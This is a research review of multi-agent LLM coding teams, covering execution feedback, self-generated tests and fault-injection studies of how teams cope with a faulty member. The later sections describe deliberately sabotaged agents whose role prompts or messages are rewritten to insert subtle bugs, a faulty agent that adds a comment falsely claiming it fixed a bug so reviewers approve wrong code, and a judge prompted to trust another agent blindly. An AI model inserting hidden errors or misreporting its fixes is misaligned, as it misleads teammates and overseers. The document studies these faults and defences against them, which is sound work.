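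The teams differed in other ways too. MetaGPT used GPT-4, which may have written better tests and made better use of the results, while Self-collaboration's compiler experiment used GPT-3.5. MetaGPT's Engineer read the results directly, but Self-collaboration's coder received them through the tester's report, which could omit or misstate them. The disagreement on HumanEval is also small in absolute terms, since with execution MetaGPT solved about seven more problems and Self-collaboration about two more. The two papers are compatible if execution helps a little when the tests are weak and more when they are strong.

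### When the report is wrong

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that the models of the time did not get better at reasoning by reviewing their own answers. It recommended using valid external feedback where available, and pointed to earlier work in which execution results had helped models repair code. The validity of an execution result depends on the test that produced it.

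Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*. Four models from 2024 each wrote a program for every problem, ran it on a set of tests and revised it up to twice if any test failed. In one condition the tests came from the benchmark, and in the other the model wrote ten of its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet began at 94.5% on HumanEval. After two rounds in which it saw the details of each failure, it reached 97.6% with the benchmark's tests but fell to 87.2% with its own. GPT-4o began at 92.1%, and rose to 95.1% with the benchmark's tests but fell to 91.5% with its own.

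About 89% of Claude's expected outputs were correct, but each set contained ten of them, so only 57% of the sets were entirely correct. For every 100 problems, about 43 sets contained a wrong expected output, while only five or six of Claude's first programs were wrong. Even if every wrong program was tested against a faulty set, about 37 correct programs would still have failed a test. False alarms must therefore have outnumbered true ones by at least six to one.

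Seen that way, a net loss of seven points is modest, because Claude must have left most of the correct programs working. The damage was smaller when Claude was told only that its program had failed, and its score after two rounds was 93.3%. Showing Claude the failed test did more damage because the test gave it a specific wrong answer to aim for.

False alarms are less of a problem when more of the initial programs are wrong. On LiveCodeBench, a set of harder competition problems, GPT-4o solved 46.0% at first and 49.1% after two rounds of being told only whether its program passed its own tests. But Claude's score fell here too, from 55.8% to 49.3%, when it was given the details.

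Chen, Tao and colleagues used the interpreter more safely by showing the model the values of the variables as the program ran, without a test verdict. GPT-4o rose from 76.5% to 79.1% on a version of MBPP with extra tests, and all four models improved slightly on LiveCodeBench, although Llama 3 lost 1.6 points on the extended MBPP. In the example above, the trace would show the loop ending before the last item, even for the list 0, 4, 6, where the final count is correct. The agent can see the infection without knowing the expected output, but it must recognize that the loop should have continued.

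### What current coding agents gain from running code

Current coding agents work on whole repositories, meaning all the files in a project. Researchers often test them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that users reported in real Python projects. The agent has to find the cause of each problem and change the code, and it succeeds if the changed code passes the benchmark's hidden tests.

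The ability to run code now seems to matter little on these problems. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) gave agents four levels of access to code execution, from none to unrestricted. Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 63% of problems with no execution and 64% with unrestricted execution. Without execution, it used 56% fewer tokens and took 48% less time. The average gap for the commercial agents was 1.25 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

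One possible explanation is that the models had seen the solutions in training. To check, *To Run or Not to Run* repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older open model whose training data ends before the release of SWE-bench Verified. It solved 10% of the problems with or without execution. This result does not rule out that explanation, because developers had publicly fixed the benchmark's problems before its release, so the fixes could still have been in the training data. A model that solves so few problems may also be too weak to benefit from execution.

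The result also covers only the mistakes that agents make on their own. A strong model seldom leaves out a colon, so the interpreter has few such syntax errors to catch. Experiments that deliberately insert mistakes can produce a very different mix of errors.

Agents that can run code also vary widely in how they use that ability. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, examined 5,000 runs by six models on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of the problems and wrote new test files for only 2.4%. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and wrote test files for 97.6%.

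Much of what these agents call testing is closer to inspecting values. For solved problems with test files, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 statements that print a value and five that check one. A printed value can reveal an error only if the agent compares it with the expected value. For example, an agent that runs `count_zeros` on 4, 6, 0 has to notice that the correct answer is not 0.

Chen, Peng and colleagues then instructed GPT-5.2 to write tests. It solved 359 of the 500 problems, as many as before, though 27 successes were new and replaced 27 earlier ones. When they asked Kimi K2 Thinking not to write tests, it solved 13 fewer problems and used 49% fewer input tokens. None of the changes in problems solved was statistically significant, but the estimate for Kimi is consistent with a loss of up to 6.4 percentage points. The agents could still run the projects' existing tests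 and short commands, so the experiment measures the value of writing new test files, not of running code in general.

The quality of the tests still seems to matter. *SWE Atlas* (2026) scores the tests that agents write partly by deliberately breaking the program and checking whether the tests fail, which measures all four conditions at once. It found that better models write fewer tests, aimed at specific gaps, that are better at catching the broken code.

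*Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026) suggests how agents can write such tests. Its system, DeskCheck, has to reason about inputs and expected outputs before it generates tests. On a sample from SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of software problems, adding this step to the validation stage raised the share of problems solved from 61% to 68%. Both versions generated and ran tests, so the gain came from working out beforehand which input to try and what the program should return.

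## What happens when one member of the team makes mistakes?

Strong coding agents now make few mistakes that an interpreter alone would catch, so researchers have to add mistakes themselves to find out how a team copes with a member that is often wrong. Huang and colleagues (a different group from the makers of AgentCoder) ran the most detailed experiment of this kind. They released a first version as *On the Resilience of Multi-Agent Systems with Malicious Agents* in 2024 and published the study at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025.

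The experiment included both MetaGPT and Self-collaboration. One result appears to be direct evidence that running code protects a team from a faulty member, but this interpretation depends on what the tested teams were able to do.

### Six teams with one faulty agent

Huang and colleagues took six existing systems and sorted them into three structures by how the agents communicate:

- In a *linear* team, work passes one way along a line of agents. They put MetaGPT and Self-collaboration here.
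- In a *flat* team, agents talk back and forth as equals. In Camel, a "User" agent gives instructions to an "Assistant" and keeps asking for improvements. In SPP, a single model plays three personas.
- In a *hierarchical* team, some agents talk among themselves under another agent. In MAD, two debaters argue and a judge decides. AgentVerse recruits experts for each task and has them work together over several rounds.

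The teams worked on four tasks: the 164 HumanEval programming problems, 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, 100 ambiguous Chinese sentences to translate into English, and 80 judgments about which of two chatbots had given the better answer. Every agent in a run used the same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. In the main experiments, one agent at a time was faulty, and the others had no warning. The faulty agent was usually one that did the work rather than one that assigned it.

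The faults came from the two methods mentioned earlier. AutoTransform rewrites an agent's role description so that it instructs the agent to make errors that are hard to notice. AutoInject uses a language model to rewrite a chosen share of the lines in an agent's messages before the other agents receive them.

Only AutoInject gives the experimenter real control over the errors. When Huang and colleagues told GPT-3.5 agents with rewritten roles to put syntax errors in 20% of their lines, the actual share averaged 1.6%. When they asked for 40%, it averaged 9.5% and ranged from 0% to 90%. Their comparison of error types therefore uses AutoInject alone. AutoInject also never alters the message that contains the team's final result, so a team that notices an error can still deliver a result without it.

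### Hierarchical teams lost the least

The table shows average scores over the four tasks, in percent.

| | Linear | Flat | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no fault | 55.6 | 54.4 | 53.0 |
| GPT-3.5, rewritten role | 38.2 | 43.9 | 46.6 |
| GPT-3.5, altered messages | 38.3 | 40.3 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o, no fault | 67.2 | 67.5 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o, rewritten role | 30.1 | 56.9 | 60.8 |
| GPT-4o, altered messages | 44.1 | 60.5 | 64.0 |
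| Average drop, in points | 23.7 | 10.5 | 5.5 |

The three structures score almost the same when no agent is faulty, but with one faulty agent, the linear teams' scores drop about four times as much as the hierarchical teams' scores. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the agent at the top of the hierarchy, which receives several versions of an answer from agents working on the same sub-task and can pick a good one. Their comparison of six systems doesn't separate the effect of having a leader from the effect of having more than one version of the work.

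The averages are also less general than they look. Self-collaboration and SPP only write programs, so MetaGPT is the only linear system and Camel the only flat one on the other three tasks. The systems differ in their roles and prompts as well as their structure, which Huang and colleagues list as a limitation. Each average combines the share of correct answers on three tasks with a translation-quality score on the fourth.

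Some smaller checks support the same conclusion. With Llama 3.1 70B and a rewritten role, the hierarchical teams lost 9.2 points, the flat teams 37.8 and the linear teams 61.9. With altered messages, the hierarchical teams lost 20.5 points, the linear teams 35.1 and the flat teams 40.2. Huang and colleagues also built two four-agent teams for the arithmetic questions. A team with one leader and three workers fell from 36% to 30% with a rewritten role and to 28% with altered messages. A team in which everyone talked to everyone fell from 28% to 20% with a rewritten role and to 16% with altered messages. There were only 50 questions, so the two teams' drops differ by only one or two answers.

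The task affected the size of the drop about as much as the team's structure did. Scores fell by an average of 22.6 points for programming, 9.9 for arithmetic, 5.4 for judging chatbot answers and 4.7 for translation. A single wrong line can make a whole program fail its tests, but a translation with one clumsy phrase scores almost the same as it would without it.

Healthy teammates repaired much of the damage. A single GPT-3.5 agent solved 58.4% of the programming problems, but only 15.2% when AutoInject altered its output and 3.9% when its role was rewritten. Teams with one faulty member averaged 39.2% with AutoInject and 44.9% with a rewritten role, which is far better than a faulty agent alone but worse than a healthy agent alone.

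Using a stronger model did not make the teams more robust. When a role was rewritten, the GPT-4o teams lost 18.2 points on average, while the GPT-3.5 teams lost 11.4. Altered messages lowered both teams' scores by about the same amount. The GPT-4o teams may have lost more from rewritten roles because a better model also follows a bad role description more faithfully. GPT-3.5 agents often stopped following their instruction to make errors once their teammates started asking for corrections.

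The damage also depends on which agent is faulty. In both Camel and MetaGPT, corrupting the agent that gives the instructions (the User or the Product Manager) did more damage than corrupting the one that carries them out. Huang and colleagues report the same for AgentVerse on arithmetic, where they made two agents faulty at once. When they rewrote the agents' roles, accuracy was 14% with a faulty solver and critic and 2% with a faulty solver and planner. When they altered messages instead, the figures were 14% and 12%, a difference of one question.

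### Errors that stop a program and errors that don't

For the programming task, Huang and colleagues compared syntactic and semantic errors, using GPT-3.5. The scores are Pass@1 in percent.

| System | Structure | No fault | Syntactic errors | Semantic errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-collaboration | linear | 76.2 | 75.6 | 40.9 |
| MetaGPT | linear | 50.0 | 29.3 | 26.8 |
| Camel | flat | 62.2 | 42.7 | 29.3 |
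| SPP | flat | 65.2 | 28.7 | 34.8 |
| MAD | hierarchical | 62.2 | 67.1 | 53.7 |
| AgentVerse | hierarchical | 72.6 | 43.3 | 49.4 |
| Average | | 64.7 | 47.8 | 39.15 |

The semantic scores are for a faulty agent with a fifth of the lines altered in every message. The six scores average 39.15, but elsewhere the paper mistakenly gives their average as 48.44.

Before reading much into single cells, we need to know how far such scores move by chance. If a team solves a proportion *p* of *n* problems, the standard error is

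√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*),

which for 164 problems is about 4 percentage points when *p* is near a half. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error of more than 5 points. Here both scores come from the same problems, so the true uncertainty may be smaller, but it would take problem-by-problem results to know. MetaGPT's 2.5-point difference between the two kinds of error is only four problems, and says little. SPP and AgentVerse both did 6.1 points *worse* with syntactic errors than with semantic ones, which is ten problems each and could also be chance. The large drops are far outside this range.

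Huang and colleagues conclude that semantic errors do more harm than syntactic ones, but this general claim needs more evidence. They suggest that models spot syntactic errors easily because broken code looks unlike most of their training code. On average, semantic errors lower scores by 25.6 points and syntactic errors by 16.9, but two thirds of that gap comes from Self-collaboration. The difference is small across the other five systems, which average 42.2% with syntactic errors and 38.8% with semantic ones.

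In the same table, the ranking of structures changes with the type of error. With semantic errors, the hierarchical teams lost 16 points on average, the linear teams 29 and the flat teams 32. With syntactic errors, the linear teams lost the least, about 11 points, against 12 for hierarchical and 28 for flat. But the linear figure averages a loss of 0.6 points for Self-collaboration and 20.7 for MetaGPT, so it doesn't represent either system. Two systems per structure are too few to say much about a structure when one of them behaves so unusually.

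The first version of the paper reported drops of 23.6% for hierarchical teams and 46.4% and 49.8% for the other two, much larger than the newer figures of 5.5, 10.5 and 23.7. The programming scores seem to explain the difference. The older figures are relative to the fault-free score, and they closely match the results in the table above for semantic errors in programming alone. The newer ones are percentage points averaged over all four tasks and both models.

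### What counted as a syntactic error

The paper's definitions of the two error types are unusual. It defines syntactic errors as mistakes that "violate logical or factual correctness", which most programmers would call semantic errors. It defines semantic errors as mistakes that are logically sound but irrelevant, or that fail to carry out the instruction.

Huang and colleagues' instructions to AutoInject are much closer to ordinary usage. For syntactic errors, they asked for broken syntax such as missing colons, missing parentheses and misspellings. For semantic errors, they asked for bugs that make the code give wrong results. So the table's terms can be read in their usual sense, except that "syntactic" in practice means roughly an error that is obvious to anyone who runs the program. A misspelled variable name, for example, doesn't break Python's grammar, and Python raises an error only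 when it reaches that line. In a separate trial, where Camel's agents wrote a Snake game, Huang and colleagues even counted a missing start-up call as a syntactic glitch.

The snake game would not run at all with the glitches that AutoInject added. With a rewritten role, it started normally, but the snake moved at an uncontrollable speed and the left arrow key sent it upwards. A check that only tests whether the program starts would have passed the second version.

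Huang and colleagues also sorted 80 errors that AutoInject had introduced into programs:

| Kind of error | Count |
|---|---|
| Wrong position or range, such as being off by one | 23 |
| Wrong calculation | 20 |
| Wrong logic | 12 |
| Wrong output or format | 9 |
| Endless loop | 6 |
| Faulty function call or other run-time problem | 6 |
| Wrong starting value | 4 |

An agent that has an interpreter but no expected results would reliably notice only the endless loops and the run-time problems, which are 12 of the 80. Some of the range errors would also crash the program, but most of the rest would go unnoticed.

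### Did a compiler protect Self-collaboration?

Self-collaboration failed one of 164 problems because of syntactic errors and 58 because of semantic errors. Huang and colleagues attribute the low number of syntactic errors to an external compiler (for Python, effectively an interpreter) that makes sure the code runs. We would expect this pattern from an interpreter, which detects syntactic errors but doesn't check whether the code solves the problem.

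It is unclear whether the Self-collaboration team had a compiler in Huang and colleagues' study. In the published version, the tester only simulates testing, and Dong and colleagues used a compiler only in a side experiment. Huang and colleagues write that they ran each system from its developers' own code and kept it as released. Released code can contain steps that a paper leaves out, so it may well have included the compiler. The scores are also inconclusive, because the team without faults solved 76.2% of the problems in the new study and 74.4% in Dong and colleagues' main experiment without a compiler, a difference of three problems. Checking both projects' released code for a step that executes the coder's program before the team accepts it would settle the question.

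MetaGPT poses a second difficulty for the idea that execution protects a team. Its published design includes executable feedback, so it should have resisted syntactic errors too, but it lost 20.7 points. Perhaps the tested version ran no code, or perhaps it ran the code too early. AutoInject alters a message after its author has finished with it, so an Engineer could run a sound program, see it pass, and send it, and AutoInject could then remove a colon. Only a check by the receiver would catch that. In Self-collaboration the tester comes after the coder, so it is in the right place to catch an altered program.

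MAD has no compiler, yet its score rose by 4.9 points, or eight problems, when syntactic errors were introduced. The rise could be chance, but there was clearly no large loss. Huang and colleagues credit the judge, which produces the final answer. Each debater also writes its own program, so if one program contains a stray bracket, the judge can choose another. Having a leader can't be the whole explanation, because AgentVerse is also hierarchical and lost 29.3 points.

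A model can also find a missing colon by reading the code. In Camel, the User agent often noticed broken code and told the Assistant to correct it. Camel did much better with syntactic errors than with semantic ones, but it still lost 19.5 points with the syntactic ones. If Self-collaboration's tester worked by reading alone, it must have been far more reliable than Camel's User. That is possible, since the tester's whole role is to inspect code and the User has several other roles.

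The explanation is consistent with Dong and colleagues' own trial, in which adding a compiler solved two more problems. Their coder was making its own mistakes, and few of those would have been missing colons. A compiler that adds almost nothing in normal use could still be decisive when somebody removes a colon from every program.

The compiler is a plausible reason for such a small loss, and perhaps the most likely one. But Huang and colleagues didn't run any system both with and without a compiler, so the tester's role or the order of work could also be the cause.

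### Two systems that differ from their published designs

The tested teams may differ in several ways, including the compiler, from the versions described in the well-known papers. Huang and colleagues say the tested versions also used direct messaging instead of a shared pool. This is hard to reconcile with keeping each framework exactly as released, and it means we can't use the results to judge how MetaGPT's message pool handles a faulty agent.

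A shared message pool could have raised the scores by letting the Engineer check a corrupted design against the original requirements, or lowered them by spreading corrupted requirements to more agents.

The label "linear" also fits the Self-collaboration team only loosely. Huang and colleagues describe linear teams as one-way assembly lines, and partly attribute those teams' poor results to this structure. But the Self-collaboration team, as published, corrects errors mainly through a loop between its tester and its coder.

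MetaGPT's score without faults is also somewhat suspect. The team solved 50.0% of the problems, while a single GPT-3.5 agent with a plain prompt solved 58.4%. Hong and colleagues had reported 85.9% for MetaGPT with GPT-4 and executable feedback. The older model probably explains much of the gap between the two MetaGPT scores, but the team also did worse than one of its members working alone, so it is doubtful that it represents the published system well.

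MetaGPT's low starting score also makes it look sturdier than Self-collaboration, the other linear team, when losses are measured in points. Semantic errors lowered MetaGPT's score by 23.2 points and Self-collaboration's by 35.3, but each drop is 46% of that team's fault-free score.

### More errors, obvious errors and reassuring comments

Huang and colleagues also varied how often the faulty agent made mistakes. They altered a fifth of the lines in each faulty message. The average programming score was 60.6% when a fifth of the agent's messages were faulty, 52.9% when two fifths were, 47.5% when three fifths were and 39.15% when all were.

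Putting more errors in each message was less harmful. Huang and colleagues kept the share of faulty messages at a fifth and altered 20%, 40% and then 60% of the lines. The score fell from 60.6% to 53.1% and then stayed about level, at 53.8%. Three of the six systems, including MetaGPT and Self-collaboration, improved slightly at the last step. Huang and colleagues think the other agents notice a badly damaged message and ask for a new one. In the terms used earlier, enough silent faults in one place become loud, even for agents that can only read. Asking for a new message helps only if that message is better. When every message was faulty, the score fell from 39.15% to 29.9% and then 22.8% as the share of altered lines rose.

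An obvious error can even improve the result. In one Camel run, the Assistant wrote a Fibonacci function that contained a mistake, and AutoInject added another just below it. The User pointed out only the new error and asked for a correction, but the Assistant fixed both while rewriting the code. Injected errors also seemed to help MAD's debaters when they were stuck repeating themselves.

In another, more worrying run, an agent noticed a bug in a function that should report whether a bank balance ever falls below zero. The faulty agent left the wrong line unchanged but added a comment saying that it had corrected the bug, and the other agent approved the code. Huang and colleagues found that comments like this could mislead all six systems into accepting wrong code.

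This is perhaps the study's clearest example of the difference between reading a program and running it. An interpreter skips comments, so the function would have returned the same wrong value with or without the reassuring comment. To catch the error by running the function, the agent would still have needed a suitable input and the right answer to compare with the result.

### Teaching agents to distrust each other

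Huang and colleagues tried two repairs on Self-collaboration and Camel. The "Challenger" is an instruction, added to each agent's role, to check the messages it receives before doing its own work. The "Inspector" is an extra agent that reads the messages between the others and rewrites any that contain errors.

With these repairs, Self-collaboration recovered almost completely. With a rewritten role, its score rose from 43.3% to 75.0%, two problems short of its fault-free score. With altered messages, it rose from 40.9% to 73.8%, four problems short. In the first version of the paper, neither repair was clearly better. The Challenger did well on Self-collaboration, while the Inspector did better on Camel.

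The recovery is striking because neither repair adds a tool. The errors in the altered messages were semantic, and the agents found most of them by reading. It seems the team could have noticed these errors before the repairs but was not checking for them.

However, the test conditions favored both repairs. Each repair tells the agents that a saboteur is, or may be, among them, and every test did include a faulty agent. An agent that distrusts everything will rarely be wrong in such a team. In an ordinary team most messages are sound, so the same distrust could raise more false alarms than true ones, and the previous section showed what can happen then.

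Lee, Kim and Woo (2026), in *MA-Mesh*, tried the two repairs together with a newer model, GPT-4.1 mini, and harder tasks such as building web applications and programs with graphical interfaces. In the tests most similar to Huang and colleagues' experiment, a hostile agent tampered with either the role descriptions or the outputs of others. The repairs did little:

| Team with both repairs | No fault | Tampered roles | Tampered outputs |
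|---|---|---|---|
| Graphical programs | 68.1% | 6.8% | 4.4% |
| Web applications | 45.3% | 15.1% | 4.1% |

Part of the problem was that, on the graphical programs, the repairs identified only 24% of the agents with tampered roles and 46% of those with tampered outputs. But identifying the affected agents wasn't enough to restore accuracy. When Lee and colleagues instead scrambled, deleted or replaced words in the agents' outputs, the repairs identified 75% of the affected agents on the web tasks, and accuracy still fell from 45.3% to 14.0%. An inspector can easily rewrite a ten-line function, but reconstructing a damaged piece of a large application is much harder and may require information that the inspector never had.

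Lee and colleagues' own system, MA-Mesh, has agents judge one another's work against the requirements of each role, and replaces any agent that keeps failing. With tampered outputs, MA-Mesh scored 52.1% on the graphical programs and 44.4% on the web tasks. Lee and colleagues also set up the rival system themselves, so the size of the gap between the two should be read with some caution. Models that were better at reading were also better at checking. With scrambled outputs, giving the checking role to Gemini 3 Flash instead of GPT-4.1 mini raised MA-Mesh's score on the graphical programs from 67.9% to 85.8%.

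Having agents check each other's work also costs money. Lee and colleagues report that the Challenger and Inspector accounted for about three quarters of the cost of running the team, $0.155 out of $0.204.

### What newer studies say about team structure

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are long out of date, so it would be useful to know whether the ranking of structures still holds with newer models. Later studies changed the faults and the teams as well as the models, so they test the general idea without repeating the experiment.

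In *MAS-FIRE* (2026), Jia and colleagues injected faults into three kinds of team. Teams with a feedback loop neutralized more than 40% of the faults that made a linear pipeline collapse, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to evaluating and running such systems. Stronger models were not consistently more robust. Both results agree with Huang and colleagues' findings.

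A larger study seems to contradict Huang and colleagues, who found that hierarchical teams did best. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 100 tasks, ranging from online shopping to software repair, with three recent models from DeepSeek and Qwen. They dropped, delayed, cut short or corrupted messages between agents. Flat teams succeeded in 53.0% of the faulty runs, compared with 3.3% for sequential teams and 3.2% for hierarchical ones.

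The way Zhou and colleagues built the teams explains most of the contradiction. In their sequential team, a worker gathers evidence and sends it through a verifier to the agent that decides. Their flat team adds a direct line from the worker to the deciding agent, which carries a copy of the evidence that the fault doesn't affect. Their hierarchical team has a supervisor and one worker, and no spare copy. Nearly all of the flat team's advantage came from faults in the final handover of evidence, when the copy was available. When a request for work went missing earlier, the structures differed by less than 0.7 points, because no evidence existed yet to copy.

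The two studies use "flat" and "hierarchical" to mean different things, so the labels alone predict little. The sturdier teams each have a second version of the work that the fault did not reach. In MAD it is another debater's program, and in Zhou and colleagues' flat team it is a second route for the evidence. This also fits the small effect of changing the model. On the same faulty runs, switching to the flat structure fixed 19% to 27% of the failures, while switching models fixed less than 5%.

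The other teams got the answer wrong less often than their 3% success rates suggest, because for some tasks Zhou and colleagues counted a run as a success only if the answer was correct and the expected evidence had reached the deciding agent. In one of their examples, the team answered correctly but the run counted as a failure because the verifier had accepted a message that was missing three pieces of evidence.

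They also found that a fault's effect depends heavily on the task, even within one team structure. In the flat team, corrupting the meaning of a message made 99.6% of shopping runs fail but only 3.1% of software-repair runs. Removing part of the content instead made all of the software-repair runs fail but only 53.0% of the shopping runs. A single resilience score for a team would hide these differences.

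## How do mistakes spread through shared messages and files?

A wrong message harms a team only if other agents build on it. How far the damage spreads depends on which agents read it and whether they can check it against other information.

### One wrong line in a requirements document

Suppose a user asks for a checkout program that gives free delivery on orders of $50 or more. The Product Manager writes "orders over $50" in the requirements, so the shop will charge for delivery on an order of exactly $50.

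In a chain, each agent reads only the previous agent's document. The Architect may correct the rule in its design, perhaps because shops usually include the threshold. It may also state the rule too vaguely, for instance as "large orders", so that the Engineer has to invent a threshold. Either way, the later agents can't check the design against the requirements.

In a shared message pool, the Architect, the Engineer and the tester all subscribe to the requirements and read "orders over $50" word for word. The Engineer writes code that charges for delivery on an order of exactly $50, the tester writes a test that expects the charge, and the test passes. The design, the code and the test agree because all three repeat the same line of the requirements, though their agreement looks like independent confirmation.

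That agreement is weak evidence that the rule is right. Suppose an agent misreads the user's request in this way one time in ten. Three agents that each read the request and erred independently would all get the rule wrong one time in a thousand. If all three instead take the rule from the requirements, they all get it wrong whenever the Product Manager does, which is one time in ten. Agents that read the request separately but run on the same model would fall somewhere in between, since they can share a misreading.

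The pool can also make mistakes easier to catch and trace. Any reader can object, and the others can see the objection. If each of three readers had a 30% chance of noticing the mistake, independently of the others, at least one would notice it 1 − 0.7³ = 66% of the time. If the pool also holds the user's request, a reader can compare a message with it. And since each message carries its sender's name, a developer can trace the wrong rule back to the requirements. But an Engineer that has already written the code still has to read the objection and redo the work.

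### Missing information and false information

*MAS-FIRE* tests how teams cope with 15 kinds of fault, eight that arise inside one agent and seven that arise between agents. Its results suggest that a shared message pool is much better at replacing missing information than at exposing false information.

| How Jia and colleagues introduce the fault | Where it arises | Faults |
|---|---|---|
| Changing prompts | between agents | unclear roles, blind trust in another agent, contradictory instructions, vague instructions |
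| Rewriting responses | inside an agent | unworkable plan, missing key information, lost memory, over-compressed context, invented facts, wrong tool, wrong values in a tool call, badly formatted tool call |
| Rerouting messages | between agents | messages returned to their sender, repeated messages, messages sent to unrelated agents |

They tested MetaGPT on HumanEval, Camel on simulated online shopping, and Table-Critic, a system that answers questions about tables, on 400 such questions. Each system ran once with GPT-5 and once with the weaker DeepSeek-V3. The robustness score is the share of tasks solved without the fault that the team still solves with it. For MetaGPT, the scores were:

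| Fault | Tasks still solved |
|---|---|
| Rerouted messages | over 93% |
| Missing key information | over 90% |
| Unworkable plan | 44% to 56% |
| Invented facts | 23% to 45% |
| Unclear roles | 24% to 32% |
| Contradictory or vague instructions | at most 14% |
| Blind trust | 0% |

An agent can often find information missing from a message in another document in the pool, but nothing prompts it to look when a message contains an invented fact. GPT-5 did better than DeepSeek-V3 with invented facts (45% against 23%), but it still lost more than half of the tasks. Jia and colleagues attribute its advantage to its tendency to compare messages with the original task, which the pool makes possible. If the user's instructions are faulty, the pool contains no correct version to compare messages with.

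Camel has no shared message pool and kept only about 67% of its tasks when key information went missing. Jia and colleagues credit the pool for MetaGPT's lead of roughly 25 points. That is plausible, but MetaGPT was tested on writing short programs and Camel on shopping, so the comparison doesn't isolate the pool's effect.

Rerouted messages did little damage because ordinary code can detect them. MetaGPT's software deletes duplicates, and its subscriptions keep irrelevant messages away from most agents, but it has no similar rule for detecting false sentences.

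Table-Critic has a judge that checks each answer and sends bad ones back for repair. It kept over 89% of its tasks when the plan was unworkable, about 45 points more than MetaGPT with DeepSeek-V3. This gap is probably the source of the "more than 40%" in the previous section, and it also comes from comparing different systems on different tasks.

In one test of Table-Critic, the team did far worse with GPT-5 than with the weaker DeepSeek-V3. Jia and colleagues told the judge to trust the answering agent unconditionally, then put errors in that agent's reasoning. The team kept only 6% of its tasks with GPT-5, because the judge usually obeyed, and 71% with DeepSeek-V3, because the judge often ignored the instruction. This is more a reason to protect the prompts of agents that check others' work than to prefer weaker models, since a judge that follows instructions is useful as long as the instructions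 are sound.

### Right answers spread too

Shared messages can spread corrections as well as mistakes. Engineers call a fault *Byzantine* when the faulty member may send anything, including different false messages to different members. By a classical result, a group can reliably agree only if fewer than a third of its members are faulty, so a group of seven can tolerate two. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025; presented at AAAI 2026) reports that a group of seven language-model agents often succeeded even when six of them were faulty.

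That result is weaker than it sounds, because the "faulty" agents were weaker models answering ten questions that such models tend to get wrong. On arithmetic word problems, 63% of the agents in a fully connected team were right before they exchanged any messages, which is more than four out of seven. Most of the supposedly faulty agents therefore gave correct answers, so the classical limit hardly applies.

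Their safety-assessment questions were a harder test, since only about two agents in seven started with the right answer. Here the layout of the team made a large difference:

| Layout | Agents right at the start | Agents right at the end | Team's answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone linked to everyone | 27% | 74% | 8 of 10 |
| Chain | 23% | 46% | 2 of 10 |
| Star with the strong model at the center | 34% | 94% | 9 of 10 |
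| Star with a weak model at the center | 23% | 34% | 1 of 10 |

The fully connected team most resembles a pool that everyone reads, and it did much better than the chain. The two stars show how much depends on the agent that everyone listens to, and MetaGPT's Product Manager is in a similar position.

Zheng and colleagues then let each agent adopt a neighbor's answer if the neighbor was more confident. They measured confidence with a small classifier trained to predict whether a model's answer was right from the model's internal activity. This time only one of the seven agents started with the right answer. At the end, all seven had it in the fully connected team, three had it in the chain, and two had it in the star with a weak center. One round of copying would produce the same numbers. In the chain, the answer spread only to the two neighbors of the agent that started with it, and in the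 star it spread only to the center.

A confident wrong answer would spread in the same way, so the method depends on good confidence scores. When the agents stated their own confidence, the fully connected team improved only from 26% to 30% on the safety questions, and a tree-shaped team fell from 20% to 9%.

### When agents know different things

In *Investigating the Adaptive Robustness with Knowledge Conflicts in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied disagreement in a programming team. A project manager directed three coders, and an executor saved and ran their program. The models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and the tasks came from HumanEval.

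In the mild form of conflict, the coders ran on different models and so knew somewhat different things. A team whose agents all used LLaMA succeeded 30.7% of the time. When Ju and colleagues replaced two of its coders with one that used Qwen and one that used InternLM, its success rate rose to 46.8%. They attribute the gain to a kind of brainstorming.

But an all-Qwen team scored 71.5%, so the mixed team had also gained a better programmer. Skill can't fully explain the result, since the mixed team beat the 35.7% average of the three single-model teams, which included an all-InternLM team that scored only 5.0%. Perhaps the agents could recognize Qwen's better code. Mixing mainly helped the weaker teams, and the Qwen team's success rate fell slightly.

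In the more serious form of conflict, one coder was edited to contain a false fact directly relevant to the task. For example, Ju and colleagues edited a coder to remove duplicates from a Python list with `distinct()`, a function that doesn't exist, instead of `set()`. Depending on the editing method, the LLaMA team's success rate was between 28.9% and 31.2%, and the Qwen team's was between 71.0% and 71.7%. Both ranges are close to the teams' scores without the false fact.

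Ju and colleagues call this self-repair, because the teams more often wrote programs that avoided the disputed function after the edit. But the increase was small, from 61.6% of Qwen's programs before the edit to between 63% and 65% afterwards. Most programs never needed the fact that the researchers had corrupted (in software-testing terms, they didn't reach the fault), which is enough to explain much of the resilience.

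They also point out that a program can usually reach the same result in several ways, whereas a factual question has one answer. That may be why earlier experiments, including their own, found that false facts spread readily through agents' conversations. A call to `distinct()` also stops a program with an error, so the mistake is easy to notice in a team with an executor. A mistaken delivery rule raises no error, and writing the Python differently doesn't avoid it.

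The teams did worse with more false beliefs, at least by one measure. When one editing method gave a LLaMA coder ten false beliefs per task instead of one, the share of attempts that produced any program fell from 99% to 62%. The success rate was already low and hardly changed, falling from 29.9% to 28.4%.

### Failures that nobody planted

Fault injection shows what a chosen mistake does, but not how often such mistakes happen. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined more than 200 records of teams at work, without adding faults. They report these failure rates with GPT-4o and Claude 3:

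| System | Task | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | using apps such as email and music services | 86.7% |
| HyperAgent | repairing software repositories | 74.7% |
| ChatDev | writing programs | 66.7% |
| Magentic-One | general assistant tasks | 62.0% |
| MetaGPT | writing programs | 60.0% |
| AG2 | olympiad problems | 41.0% |

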